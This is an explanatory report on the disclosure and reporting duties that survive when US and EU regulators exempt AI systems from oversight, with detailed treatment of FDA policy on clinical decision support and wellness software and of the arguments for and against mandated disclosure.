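# Transparency duties for AI systems that regulators choose not to oversee

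## What does it mean for a regulator to decline to oversee an AI system?

Many rules that apply to artificial intelligence (AI) are older than the systems they now cover. In the United States, software that helps diagnose a disease may count as a medical device regulated by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A model that decides who gets a loan is subject to lending statutes that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) helps enforce. The European Union also has a general AI law, the AI Act, which imposes heavier duties on systems it classes as high-risk.

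Regulatory oversight usually has two parts. Premarket review is a regulator's check of a product before a firm may sell or use it. Post-market reporting gives the regulator information on how the product performs and what harm it does after release. Regulators and legislatures often exempt a system from one or both because the risk looks low, nobody is sure how an old rule applies to a new product, or they want to observe a trial before writing a new rule. An exempted system is an AI system that they have excused from all or part of this oversight.

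Release from oversight can take several legal forms, which differ in how much protection the firm gets and in whether the regulator ever finds out that the system exists.

### Four instruments

Enforcement discretion is a regulator's stated choice not to enforce a rule that still legally applies. The FDA uses it for much health software. *FDA's Enforcement Discretion Policy* (2024), an explainer from the US National Institutes of Health, sorts software functions into those that are not medical devices, those that may be devices but for which the FDA uses enforcement discretion, and those on which it concentrates its oversight. The FDA says it uses discretion for the second group because these products "pose lower risk to the public".

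Developers do not have to apply for this treatment. They decide for themselves whether their products qualify by answering questions on the FDA's website. A "yes" at the right point in the FDA's *Does Device Software Functions (DSF) and Mobile Medical Applications (MMA) Guidance Apply* suggests that the policy covers the product, but answering the questions does not put it on any official list. The FDA says it does not intend to enforce the requirements "at this time", so developers have no promise that the policy will continue.

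A no-action letter is a regulator's written statement to a named firm, issued at the firm's request, that it does not intend to act against a described activity. According to *No-Action Letters*, from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a firm sets out its facts, and SEC staff may reply that on those facts they would not recommend enforcement. The staff can change their position later, and they sometimes let other firms in substantially similar circumstances rely on the same letter.

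These letters vary a lot in how firmly they bind the regulator. At the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which oversees derivatives markets, a no-action letter binds only the division that issued it, while an "exemptive letter" binds the whole Commission, under federal regulations (eCFR). Under the policy the CFPB published in the Federal Register (2016), staff would say only that they had "no present intention" to recommend action, and they could revoke the letter at any time. The CFPB's *Policy Statement on No-Action Letters* (2025) offered a stronger letter, signed by the Bureau's director and good for two years, with a commitment not to bring an action over the described product while the letter stood. Even if the Bureau ended a letter early, it would not normally penalise the firm for what it had done under the letter.

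The CFPB withdrew the stronger policy, introduced in January 2025, on 12 May 2025, according to Morgan Lewis' *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining*. America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB* also lists it. The CFPB had set up an earlier version in 2019 and scrapped it in 2022, according to Mayer Brown's *New Action on No-Action Letters* (2025).

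A regulatory sandbox is a time-limited programme in which selected firms operate under relaxed rules while a regulator supervises them. Under the Utah Legislature's *Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy Amendments* (2026), a firm applies to the state's AI office for an agreement that eases particular laws, as in a pilot that lets an AI system renew prescriptions. The firm must show that it has the expertise and money to run the trial and a plan to monitor the risks. The agreement initially lasts up to 12 months, with up to two 12-month extensions, and the office may end it at any time for any reason. The Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Sandbox Program* (2025) gives participants more security. It allows tests of up to 36 months, which the state can extend for good cause. During the test, neither the attorney general nor a state agency may punish a participant for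 breaking a waived law, although a core set of the state's AI prohibitions cannot be waived.

A legislative exemption is a provision in a statute that frees a class of systems from some or all duties. The most important US example for medicine dates from December 2016. Congress then removed certain software, including some programs that support clinicians' decisions, from the legal definition of a medical device, according to FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). This software is exempt from the FDA's premarket and post-market requirements for devices, as the law firm Haynes Boone's *A New Era for Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) notes. Under the same law, the FDA can return clinical decision support software to the device definition, but only by making a formal finding and issuing a final order.

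The FDA's January 2026 guidance on clinical decision support software involves both a statutory exemption and enforcement discretion. Since at least 2022, the agency has held that software giving a specific diagnostic or treatment output falls outside the exemption Congress created. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the FDA kept its interpretation of the statute but added enforcement discretion for software that gives a single recommendation. The new policy applies when "only one option is clinically appropriate" (quoted in FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*) and the software otherwise meets the statutory criteria.

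Two programs that a doctor might find hard to tell apart can have different legal status. One offers several reasonable treatments and meets all of Congress's criteria, so it is not a device. The other offers the only reasonable treatment, so it is still a device, but the FDA has chosen not to oversee it and could reverse that choice by rewriting its guidance. The developer initially decides which category its program falls into, and Covington notes that the FDA has not defined how to judge when a single recommendation is clinically appropriate.

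| Instrument | Who grants it | Does it bind the regulator or a court? | How long it lasts | Who can revoke it | Must the firm apply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcement discretion | The regulator, usually for a whole class of products | Neither; it states a present intention | No fixed term | The regulator | No; the firm assesses itself |
| No-action letter | The regulator or its staff, for a named firm | Sometimes the issuing office or agency; not a court | Two years under the CFPB's 2025 policy; elsewhere often until staff change their position | The regulator or its staff | Yes, though the SEC sometimes lets similar firms rely on a letter |
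| Regulatory sandbox | A government office, often together with the agency whose rule it relaxes | It can bar officials from acting on waived rules, as in Texas; private suits depend on the programme | Usually one to three years, with extensions | The office that runs it; in Utah, for any reason | Yes |
| Legislative exemption | The legislature | Both, although they may dispute where its edges lie | No fixed term, unless the statute sets an end date | The legislature; for US clinical decision support software also the FDA, by a final order | Usually not; the firm assesses itself |

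### The legal basis in the United States

The leading US authority on non-enforcement is the Supreme Court's *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985). Prisoners on death row had asked the FDA to act against the use of certain drugs in lethal injections, and the agency refused. The Court held that judges should presume they cannot review such a refusal, since an agency is better placed than a court to weigh its own resources and priorities. It also held that Congress can overcome the presumption by writing guidelines for how the agency must use its enforcement powers. The Court left open what happens when an agency has "consciously and expressly adopted a general policy" so extreme that it abdicates its statutory responsibilities.

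That open question is somewhat relevant to AI, because a published policy covering a whole class of software is closer to a general policy than the single refusal in *Chaney* was. Justice Brennan, concurring, added that the Court had not decided whether courts can review an agency's refusal to enforce a regulation still in effect. Still, leaving low-risk products alone to concentrate on riskier ones is the kind of priority-setting the Court had in mind, and a policy would have to go much further to look like abdication.

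### What the exemption leaves in force

A court that declines to review an agency's decision not to act can still hear a case against the firm. Dowd's short summary of the ruling, *Heckler v. Chaney (1985)*, explains that an agency's inaction does not prevent people with legal standing from suing. In its 2025 policy, the CFPB wrote that a no-action letter "cannot bind, and never could bind" state governments or private plaintiffs. A borrower who believed that a lender's AI model had discriminated against her could therefore sue under the fair-lending statute, even if the lender held a no-action letter about that model.

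Other agencies also keep their powers. When the CFPB consulted on its 2016 policy on no-action letters, some commenters asked it to make the letters binding on other regulators, and two warned that a letter would be of little use to a bank whose own supervisor thought the product unlawful. The Bureau declined to change the policy. State sandboxes have a similar limit because a state cannot waive federal law. Texas requires applicants to prove that they comply with any applicable federal AI laws, and an agency may recommend removing a participant whose system breaks any federal law. In Utah, a participant must still obey every requirement that its agreement does not expressly waive, modify or clarify.

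General consumer protection law usually still applies as well. The AI Act does not affect EU rules on consumer protection and product safety, as the text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. The Act also exempts research and development before a system reaches the market, but that exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions.

The clearest exception is a sandbox the CFPB ran alongside its no-action letters. RegReport's *CFPB finalizes no-action letter (NAL) policy* (2019) describes a "safe harbor" from liability under three federal statutes on lending and electronic payments. It covered the conduct specified in a firm's approval, provided the firm complied in good faith with the approval's terms. For that conduct, the customer could lose a legal claim as well as the regulator's protection. The Texas statute is narrower because it restrains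 the attorney general and state agencies but contains no similar bar on private suits.

The choice of instrument also affects private lawsuits. Under enforcement discretion, the rule is still law, so a private plaintiff may be able to invoke it if the statute gives private parties a right to sue. A legislative exemption removes the rule, so the plaintiff has to rely on general law such as negligence.

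### The duties that may survive, and who they serve

A surviving duty is a duty to disclose or report that still binds an exempted system, which in practice means the firm responsible for it. Six kinds recur across health, finance, transport and general AI law:

- Registration is an entry in an official list stating that a system exists, who is responsible for it and, where relevant, which exemption it claims. The EU kept a duty of this sort for providers in its 2026 amendments to the AI Act, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* (2026).
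- User notice is a statement to the person affected that AI is in use, with whatever else the rule requires. Utah's agreements must specify any disclosures that the firm owes to consumers.
- Documentation for the buyer is a written account of how the system works, what data its developer used, how well it performed in tests and where it should not be used.
- An incident report covers one harmful event and is due within a set time.
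- A periodic report gives regular totals, such as uses, errors and complaints. Texas asks sandbox participants for one every quarter, covering performance, risk mitigation and feedback from the people using the system.
- An exit report is a final account of results when an exemption or trial ends.

Actual rules do not always fit these categories. Under the CFPB's 2025 policy, a firm had to tell the Bureau about material changes to the information in its application and about signs that the product was not performing as anticipated. This duty is close to incident reporting, but it could cover a problem that had not yet harmed anyone, and the policy set no deadline in days.

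Readers also need to use incident reports and periodic reports together. Ten reported errors in a hundred uses is a far higher rate than ten in a million. To judge a count of incidents, readers need a denominator, such as the number of uses, miles or patients, which normally has to come from a periodic report.

These duties serve the regulator, the buyer, the affected person and the public. For example, a hospital buying diagnostic software wants to know whether it works on patients like its own. The affected person is the patient, who may only want to know that a program had a part in the diagnosis and whom to ask about it. The public includes researchers and journalists, who can compare products in a way that no single patient can.

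Disclosure to one audience does not inform the others. In Texas the quarterly reports go to a state department, which must keep trade secrets and other sensitive information confidential. The department gives the legislature an annual report with the number of participants, the overall performance of the systems and any recommended changes to the law. A person on whom a firm tests its system might learn nothing from either report. The CFPB's 2025 policy was more open at the start of the process because the Bureau would post each application online, take public comments for 60 days and publish any letter it granted.

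### Two near cases

Some products have never needed premarket review. For example, no US federal agency approves a car's automated driving software before the car goes on the road, and the law treats cars in general the same way. A reporting duty for such a product is an ordinary rule, not a condition of an exemption. Evidence from these products can show what post-market reporting detects when no regulator has checked the product first, but it is less useful for judging whether a firm will meet conditions it accepted to avoid review.

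Weak enforcement is a separate case, in which the rule applies to everyone it names but the regulator seldom acts on it. A CFPB registry shows how this can gradually become enforcement discretion. The Bureau had required certain nonbank financial firms to register legal orders against them. In April 2025 it announced that it would not "prioritize enforcement" against firms that missed the deadlines, and it later rescinded the rule. By then only about 110 firms had registered, of roughly 4,000 the Bureau had expected the rule to affect, according to Orrick's *CFPB rescinds its nonbank registry rule in full* (2025).

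The Bureau announced that it would not enforce the disclosure duty itself, which meets the definition of enforcement discretion. In the exemptions above, by contrast, a regulator or legislature relaxes its control over a product and may keep a duty to disclose in return. The registry is therefore evidence about how firms treat a disclosure rule once they expect no penalty. Even for that purpose, the figure needs care, because it does not separate firms that ignored a rule they considered binding from firms that were waiting for the rule to end.

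## Why should any duty to disclose outlast an exemption?

Whoever exempts an AI system makes a prediction about it. The FDA expects the health software it leaves alone to do little harm. A state that signs a sandbox agreement expects the trial to bring benefits, or at least lessons, worth the risk. The main argument for surviving duties concerns what happens when such a prediction is wrong:

1. An exemption rests on a prediction that a system will do little harm, or enough good to justify the harm.
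2. Some of these predictions will be wrong.
3. The firm will usually find out before the regulator does, and it has reasons to keep quiet.
4. Without a duty to report, the regulator learns late or never, so the exemption stays in place after the reason for it has gone.

Few people would dispute the first two steps. On the third, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) argue in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* that AI companies may learn about new risks as they emerge, while the US government lacks the ability to identify those risks, verify them and act. A developer of diagnostic software, for example, receives the complaints and can see which hospitals use the program on patients unlike those it was tested on. A regulator that skipped premarket review has no file on the program.

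The fourth step is more open to doubt, because regulators have other ways to find out about harm. Patients sue, doctors publish case reports and journalists investigate. How well these substitutes work depends on the harm. A car crash is obvious, but when a program recommends the wrong treatment, the patient's decline may look like the disease taking its course. The substitutes are also better at exposing needless regulation than wrongful exemption. A firm that is regulated needlessly knows it and can complain, whereas the patients of a wrongly exempted program may not know that it played any part.

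Reports also make a regulator's other powers usable. The power to rewrite guidance or end a sandbox agreement does little good if officials never hear of a reason to use it.

Guha and colleagues caution against a rush to regulate AI heavily, but they recommend reporting of harmful events, partly because officials need only limited technical knowledge to run a reporting system. A disclosure rule also requires less agreement than a ban. Lawmakers would have to agree that the harms of police facial recognition outweigh its benefits before banning it, but they could require police departments to disclose it if they agreed only that the public should know. Similarly, legislators who disagree about how risky an exempted product is can still agree to collect information about its risks.

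### Learning, redress and fairness

A related argument treats exemptions as experiments. *In Defense of Big Waiver* (2013), by the law professors David Barron and Todd Rakoff, defends statutes that let an agency set aside major requirements Congress wrote. A review of the article in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, gives an example. In July 2012, the Obama administration invited states to seek waivers from some federal requirements of the Temporary Assistance for Needy Families welfare programme, provided that they had alternative programmes for increasing employment among the poor.

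When an exemption comes with a duty to disclose, the government gives up a rule and learns whether something else works. A regulatory sandbox serves much the same purpose, and it fails if nobody collects the results. The argument for an exit report is that a firm that quietly abandons an unsuccessful trial leaves the next applicant to repeat it. This argument fits a time-limited trial better than a permanent exemption, which isn't designed as an experiment. Even in a sandbox, firms that volunteer may be more careful than others, so good results may not carry over to a whole industry.

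A simpler argument is that people need disclosure to seek redress. Most exemptions leave private lawsuits possible, but a person cannot sue over an AI system, or even complain about it, without knowing that someone used it. Guha and colleagues point to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, under which US lenders must tell rejected applicants why they refused the loan. An applicant can use that notice to spot an error in her file or begin to suspect discrimination. It does not matter much if most people ignore such notices, since only someone with a grievance has to read one. But the notice has to contain something she can use, which can be hard to supply. Guha and colleagues warn that it is uncertain whether techniques for explaining a single prediction are technically sound, so for some systems a firm may be able to say little more than that AI played a part in the decision.

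Fairness between firms is a weaker reason. A company whose product went through premarket review pays for the review and then reports failures, while an exempted competitor may do neither. But many exemptions are meant to lower costs, and one firm's burden is a poor reason to burden another. The argument is stronger when it concerns incentives. Where firms assess themselves, a big difference in duties rewards them for redesigning or relabelling a product to qualify for the exemption. After the United States restricted exports of powerful chips, Nvidia designed slower ones that fell below the threshold, as Guha and colleagues recount. Regulators will sometimes welcome a redesign, such as one that drops a risky feature. When only the label changes, a reporting duty that applies to both exempted and regulated products reduces the reward, and a public register lets competitors challenge doubtful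 claims.

### The case against

The best-known attack on disclosure as a regulatory tool is *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, by two American law professors (Ben-Shahar and Schneider 2010). It reviewed studies of loans, medical consent and online contracts, and concluded that people often do not read disclosures, do not understand them when they do, and decide no better for having them. In one study it cites, about one person in 1,000 scrolled through the standard terms of an online contract, and the median visit lasted 29 seconds. Patients who had just heard a careful explanation of their treatment could commonly answer only a third to a half of simple questions about it. People also face so many disclosures that they could not master them all even if each were clear. Critics of AI model cards likewise claim that clinicians did not open them. *More Than You Wanted to Know* (Ben-Shahar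 2014) says that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good".

Much of this evidence does not bear on reports to a regulator. Ben-Shahar and Schneider defined the disclosure they criticized as standard information that a lawmaker makes one party give another so that the recipient can choose wisely. User notices often fit that definition, but incident reports do not, because their main reader is an official whose job is to read them. Ben-Shahar and Schneider also doubted that expert readers could justify mandated disclosure, since consumer groups can get information without a mandate, often by testing products. That objection seems wrong for exempted AI systems, at least for incidents, because a consumer group can test a program but cannot see the errors recorded in a developer's files.

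Some disclosure policies have clearly changed behaviour. Fung, Graham and Weil (2007), in *Full Disclosure*, studied 18 of them and found that a policy worked when the information became part of decisions that people were already making. Readers had to find it useful and easy to understand at the moment of choice. The disclosing organisation had to notice how readers reacted, and care. They then used existing research to rate eight US policies:

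| Rating | Policies |
|---|---|
| Highly effective | Corporate financial reports; restaurant hygiene grades in Los Angeles; data on mortgage lending |
| Moderately effective | Nutrition labels; reports of toxic pollution; information on hazardous chemicals at work |
| Ineffective | Patient safety reports in New York and Pennsylvania; advance notice of plant closings and mass layoffs |

The mortgage data may be the closest model for exempted AI. Few borrowers looked at the data when choosing a lender, but bank regulators and community groups used it, and the groups cited its evidence of racial discrimination to press banks to change. Bank executives paid most attention when they wanted to merge with another bank, because regulators then reviewed their lending record. A firm with an exempted system also needs the regulator's approval, in its case to keep the exemption. The pollution reports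 had a different effect. Some chief executives said that having to sign them made them pay attention to their company's total pollution for the first time.

The hospital reports are a warning for health AI. Patients found the data technical and hard to get, and Fung and colleagues note that doctors may avoid the sickest patients to improve their figures. Overall, the evidence is fairly strong against notices meant to help lay people choose, but much weaker against reports that officials or organised groups will use. But even Ben-Shahar and Schneider accepted in 2010 that the Los Angeles restaurant grades seemed to work.

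Small firms have a separate complaint about cost. Ben-Shahar and Schneider argue that much of the cost of disclosure is fixed, because a firm must collect information, draft forms and train staff whether it has a hundred customers or a million. Johns Hopkins Hospital, a large organisation, spent $114,528 setting up its programme to comply with a single law on telling patients about advance directives. A similar bill might cancel much of what a start-up saved through the exemption.

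The usual way to limit the burden on small firms is to scale the duties. US securities law requires less of smaller companies, as Guha and colleagues note, and New York City's calorie-labelling rule covers only restaurant chains with at least 15 outlets. Scaling suits some duties better than others. Periodic reports cost money every quarter, while incident reporting costs little in a year without incidents, apart from monitoring for them. A blanket exemption for small firms would be harder to defend than scaling, because a three-person company can sell a dangerous program to a large hospital.

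Lawyers may object that a duty to report could discourage the monitoring that makes reports useful. A firm that reports an error creates a document that a plaintiff can use against it, while a firm that never looks for errors has nothing to report. Some of this exposure is intended, since redress is supposed to allow lawsuits over real injuries. But firms may also hide or reshape what they find. Fung and colleagues describe companies that reduced pollution only on paper, by changing how they estimated it. Legislators can respond by keeping some reports confidential or barring their use as an admission of fault, and by punishing concealment more heavily than error. Each protection has a drawback, because a report that a plaintiff cannot see does little for redress.

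Registration can also mislead, because a hospital that finds a program on an official list may assume that officials checked it. Guha and colleagues warn that incomplete disclosure gives false assurance. For example, US Customs and Border Protection at first left its heavily used facial recognition system out of a public inventory of federal AI uses, so a reader who trusted the inventory would have missed it. Entries that look accurate can also go unchecked. In 1994 the US Government Accountability Office found that the accuracy of about 500,000 food labels would depend largely on the food industry.

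A plain statement on each entry that no regulator has reviewed the product would help, though if Ben-Shahar and Schneider are right, people will skip it. Forbidding firms to advertise their registration as approval would probably be more effective. Officials also have to avoid turning registration into approval by judging entries before accepting them. Guha and colleagues observe that some registration schemes already work like licensing, and a firm that must wait for a regulator's acceptance has lost much of its exemption.

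The last objection, from Ben-Shahar and Schneider, is that lawmakers who pass a disclosure rule may feel that they have dealt with a problem and avoid harder, more effective measures. In *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure* (2015), they urge policymakers to ask instead which problems need meaningful regulation. This objection has little force if a regulator has already decided to exempt a product, because the alternative to an exemption with reports is an exemption without them. It is much stronger if the promise of reports persuades a hesitant legislature to grant the exemption. A reporting duty that nobody enforces could then leave the public worse off than no duty.

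### A break-even calculation

These arguments are easier to weigh with rough sizes attached. A duty pays for itself when

p × h × t × q > c

Here p is the chance that the exempted system is harmful, h is the harm a harmful system does each year, and t is how many years sooner reporting leads to discovery. The chance that the firm reports and the regulator acts on the report is q, and c is the combined cost of the duty to the firm and the regulator, per system.

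The following numbers are invented. Suppose that one exempted system in 50 is harmful (p = 0.02), that a harmful system does $5 million of damage a year, and that reports reveal the problem two years sooner. If every harmful system led to a report and every report led to action (q = 1), the duty would be worth 0.02 × $5 million × 2, or $200,000 per system. It is worth $60,000 if q = 0.3 and $10,000 if q = 0.05. A duty that costs $30,000 per system therefore saves more than it costs at q = 0.3 but not at q = 0.05, although the systems are equally dangerous in both cases. It breaks even at q = 0.15.

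q is the share of harmful systems that firms report, multiplied by the share of those reports that officials act on. If firms report six in ten harmful systems and officials act on half of the reports, q is 0.3. If firms report half and officials act on one report in ten, q is 0.05. q cannot exceed the reporting rate, because officials cannot act on reports that firms never file. That rate can be low. Guha and colleagues cite a study in which almost 55% of sampled clinical trials broke federal reporting rules.

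The other terms matter too. If only one system in 500 is harmful, the duty is worth $6,000 even with q = 0.3, which might cover a registry entry and an occasional incident report but probably not detailed quarterly statistics. But once an exempted product is on the market, the regulator can do little about p or h directly. It has more control over q, through the length of the form, the penalty for not reporting and the number of staff who read the reports.

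The calculation leaves out some benefits, such as redress, lessons from a trial, and problems that a firm fixes because it would otherwise have to report them. It also leaves out some harms, such as false alarms that drive a useful product off the market.

The overall compliance rate can also mislead, because q depends on the firms whose systems do harm. Among 100 exempted systems with p = 0.02, about two are harmful. If 98 firms report on time and the two that stay silent have the harmful systems, compliance is 98% but q is zero. Fear of lawsuits makes this pattern more likely, since reporting is riskiest for the firms with the most to report.

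## What must health software report when the FDA does not review it?

Developers of most health software that the FDA does not review do not have to report anything to the agency. The FDA's reporting rules do not apply to software that Congress excluded from the definition of a medical device, and the agency usually waives them for other software when it waives review. Software that advises clinicians must still meet one condition, on what they can see of its reasoning, but no official checks in advance whether it does. In 2026 the FDA started a small pilot in which firms must request an exemption and offer data in return.

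### Four criteria for clinical decision support

The exclusion for clinical decision support software is section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added through the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. As Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) recounts, software has to meet four statutory criteria to fall outside the device definition. In simplified form, the developer must intend the software to:

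1. avoid acquiring, processing or analysing medical images, signals from laboratory tests, and patterns or signals from equipment such as heart monitors;
2. display, analyse or print medical information, either about a patient or of a general kind, such as clinical guidelines;
3. support or give recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease;
4. let that professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on the software when deciding about a patient.

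The first two criteria concern the software's input data. Software that uses a potassium level from a patient's record can qualify, because the level is medical information, but software that calculates the level from a laboratory instrument's raw signal cannot. The FDA likewise treats a single blood glucose result as information but the readings from a continuous glucose monitor as a pattern, though it recognises a continuum between the two. It reads the third criterion as allowing lists of options, including ranked lists, but not a single answer. Since the criterion mentions only professionals, a program that advises patients or their carers is a device.

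Software that meets all four criteria can still be a device. The exclusion does not cover software in the highest-risk class of devices. The FDA can also, after giving notice and taking comments, bring a program back under the device rules if it finds the program "reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences". Officials would need evidence of harm to make that finding, and developers of excluded software have no duty to send them any.

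### A label that no one has to file

The fourth criterion works as a transparency condition. To meet it, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling should:

- state its purpose, its intended users and the patients it is for;
- identify the data it needs, how to obtain them and how good they must be;
- describe in plain language how the developer built and tested the algorithm, including the data used and the results of clinical studies;
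- show relevant facts about the individual patient with each recommendation, including any missing or corrupted data.

A developer that did all this would produce a fairly good label. A doctor with mostly elderly patients could learn that the developer had tested the program on younger people, and treat its advice with more caution. The FDA wants adequate background information from every developer, however complex or secret its algorithm. It also advises putting the most important facts first so that clinicians aren't overwhelmed. A separate federal rule, since withdrawn, required certified health record software to show users similar facts, called source attributes.

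The FDA's list of disclosures is only a recommendation, and a developer may meet the criterion in another way. The binding requirement is in the statute, and it depends on what the developer intends the software to do. Developers do not have to show that clinicians actually review anything. The FDA notes that some may need usability tests to evaluate whether their approach works, but it does not ask them to submit the results. Its list also does not include errors found after release.

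If a developer hides the basis of its software's recommendations, the software fails the criterion and is therefore a device, which the developer may have been selling without the authorisation it needed. Hiding the basis does not break a disclosure rule as such. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) warns clients that the more of a "black box" their software is to clinicians, the greater the risk that the FDA will assert that it is a device.

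The threat of being regulated as a device is serious and gives a cautious company a good reason to explain its product, but it has two weaknesses. First, the FDA can act only if an official hears of the program and sees what it shows clinicians. Second, the penalty is all or nothing. If a developer leaves out one unflattering study, the FDA can either ignore the omission or treat the whole program as a device, and it may be reluctant to regulate the program over a single missing result.

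Clinicians may also make little use of the information. The FDA says that automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions, gets worse when people must act quickly, so it does not accept that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions can meet the fourth criterion. For other software, it assumes that a clinician with enough time can check the reasoning. The research that Ben-Shahar and Schneider reviewed gives some reason for doubt, although a doctor about to sign a prescription has more at stake than someone accepting an online shop's terms.

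### What the FDA changed in January 2026

On 6 January 2026 the FDA issued new versions of its guidance on decision support software and on general wellness products. Its commissioner, Marty Makary, said they were meant to cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation in AI. FDA Law Blog pointed out that neither document specifically mentioned AI, and that the FDA had not sought public comment, which is unusual for changes that are more than minor. The criteria are the same whatever technique the software uses, so a simple risk calculator and a large neural network face the same test. The FDA reissued the decision support guidance on 29 January.

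According to Covington, critics of the previous version, from 2022, including the chairman of the Senate health committee, argued that the FDA had imposed conditions with arguably no basis in the statute. The FDA's main concession was the enforcement discretion for single recommendations.

The FDA gives pairs of examples to show where the concession stops:

| The FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements for software that... | It still intends to oversee the same kind of software if it... |
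|---|---|
| recommends a specific antibiotic from the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and past antibiotic use | also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose bacterial infections |
| predicts the risk of future heart and circulation problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | predicts the risk for the next 24 hours |
| sends patients with chronic low back pain either to conservative care or to a spine specialist | recommends care for acute back pain after an injury |

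These distinctions depend on urgency and the kind of data the software uses, not on how often the software is wrong.

Software under this policy must still meet the other criteria, including the transparency condition. The FDA otherwise does not intend to enforce the Act's requirements for such software, including premarket review, registration and adverse event reporting. Because the software is still a device, the FDA could have excused it from review and kept enforcing the reporting rules. It could not do that for software that Congress excluded.

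The FDA's decision has a reasonable defence. If software that gives one recommendation had to report and software that gives a ranked list did not, a developer could escape the duty by adding a second option that no sensible doctor would choose. The 2022 policy created the same incentive with more at stake, because software that gave a single answer could face full device regulation. Applying the same reporting duty to both kinds of software would remove the incentive, but Congress would have to act to impose it on the excluded kind.

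### Wellness products

The FDA's *General Wellness* (2026) covers low-risk products for purposes such as fitness, sleep, stress and weight control. The FDA does not intend to examine whether these products are devices or, if they are, whether they comply with the device rules. The rules it names include registration and listing, premarket notification, labelling, manufacturing quality and Medical Device Reporting, which requires manufacturers to report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions connected with their devices. The FDA also states that a product covered by the policy has not thereby been shown to be safe or effective.

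The new version of the FDA's policy can also cover products that use non-invasive sensors to estimate blood pressure, blood glucose or oxygen saturation, if the maker intends the figures only for wellness. The figures may resemble clinical values only if the maker has validated them. The maker may do its own testing, and the FDA does not ask to see the tests. The policy does not cover products that people use to decide on treatment, such as a medication dose.

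One of the conditions restricts what users learn. When a reading is out of range, a wellness product may suggest that seeing a health professional might help, but it may not name a disease or call the reading abnormal. The FDA understandably does not want unreviewed wristbands diagnosing people, but this means that someone whose blood pressure is dangerous will get a vague warning. Covington's *FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products* (2026) also identifies ambiguities in the policy that companies may find hard to handle.

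The FDA sometimes enforces the boundary. It sent a warning letter to Whoop, a maker of wearable trackers, over a blood pressure feature. *FDA drops Whoop warning letter over blood pressure feature* (Reuter, 2026) reports that the agency dropped the letter after Whoop changed the feature to meet the requirements for wellness devices. So the threat of losing an exemption can change a product. But Whoop sells to the public, which makes its features and advertising easy for officials to inspect. They are much less likely to find a dosing program inside a hospital's record system.

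### No register of exempted software

The FDA normally learns what is on the market because manufacturers must register their sites and list the devices they make there. Developers of excluded software do not have to do either, and the FDA does not enforce these duties for wellness products or for software that gives a single recommendation. No official register of this software exists, so nobody knows how many such programs doctors use, which exemption each relies on or how many patients they affect.

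| Status of the software | Premarket review | Registration and listing | Adverse event reports | What the developer must show clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Device that the FDA reviews | Required | Required | Required | Device labelling |
| Excluded decision support | None | None | None | Enough to review the basis of a recommendation, or it becomes a device |
| Decision support with a single recommendation, under the 2026 policy | Not enforced | Not enforced | Not enforced | The same, or it loses the FDA's enforcement discretion |
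| Low-risk wellness product | Not enforced, or not a device | Not enforced, or not a device | Not enforced, or not a device | Nothing specific, though its claims must stay within wellness |

FDA review has not produced much evidence of benefit to patients either. TechTarget's *Less than 1% of FDA-cleared AI devices tested for clinical benefits* (2026) reports on a study that found only three of more than 1,300 AI devices had been evaluated for patient outcomes, so exempted software is not necessarily less tested. But researchers could count the cleared devices because the FDA publishes its decisions on them. To repeat the study for excluded software, they would first have to find out what exists.

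### TEMPO: discretion on request

Under the FDA's Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes pilot (*TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot*), a firm asks the agency to state that it does not intend to enforce certain requirements against a particular device. This is much like a no-action letter, with the limits on participation and attention to results found in a sandbox. The pilot depends on ACCESS, a Medicare payment model that makes recurring payments for managing a patient's chronic condition. The FDA's discretion applies only when a firm offers the device to or through organisations in ACCESS. To sell it elsewhere for the same purpose, the firm generally needs ordinary authorisation.

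The FDA expects to choose up to about ten manufacturers in each of four clinical areas. Two cover heart, kidney and metabolic conditions, one at earlier stages and one at later stages. The third is chronic musculoskeletal pain, and the fourth is depression and anxiety. A device must not present a potential for serious risk, and patients must use it alongside clinician-supervised outpatient treatment. The manufacturer must have a US legal entity and keep its quality records at an FDA-registered US site so that the FDA can inspect them.

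An application starts with a short statement that identifies the device, its intended use and the rules the firm wants relaxed. The FDA then asks some applicants for more. The main terms are:

- The firm should register and list its device, which the FDA generally expects of all participants.
- It should supply data showing that the device is adequately safe and could reasonably be expected to benefit patients.
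- It should have a plan to limit risks and to collect, monitor, analyse and report real-world data, meaning data from ordinary use.
- It should propose performance goals and a statistical plan for measuring patient outcomes.
- It should propose interim reports on matters such as adverse events, new risks and progress. The FDA's example of a schedule is every six months.
- It should propose a date for a marketing submission, because the FDA expects participants to seek authorisation eventually.

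The performance goals may be the most useful item on the list. A firm that commits to a goal and a method of analysis before it has results will find it harder to pick a flattering measure later. The marketing submission also helps, because it gives the firm its own reason to collect good data.

However, the FDA describes most of these items as information that "may be helpful", and it agrees with each firm which requirements to relax. Two participants could therefore have quite different reporting schedules. Outsiders would not know, because the FDA's public list of participants omits the terms.

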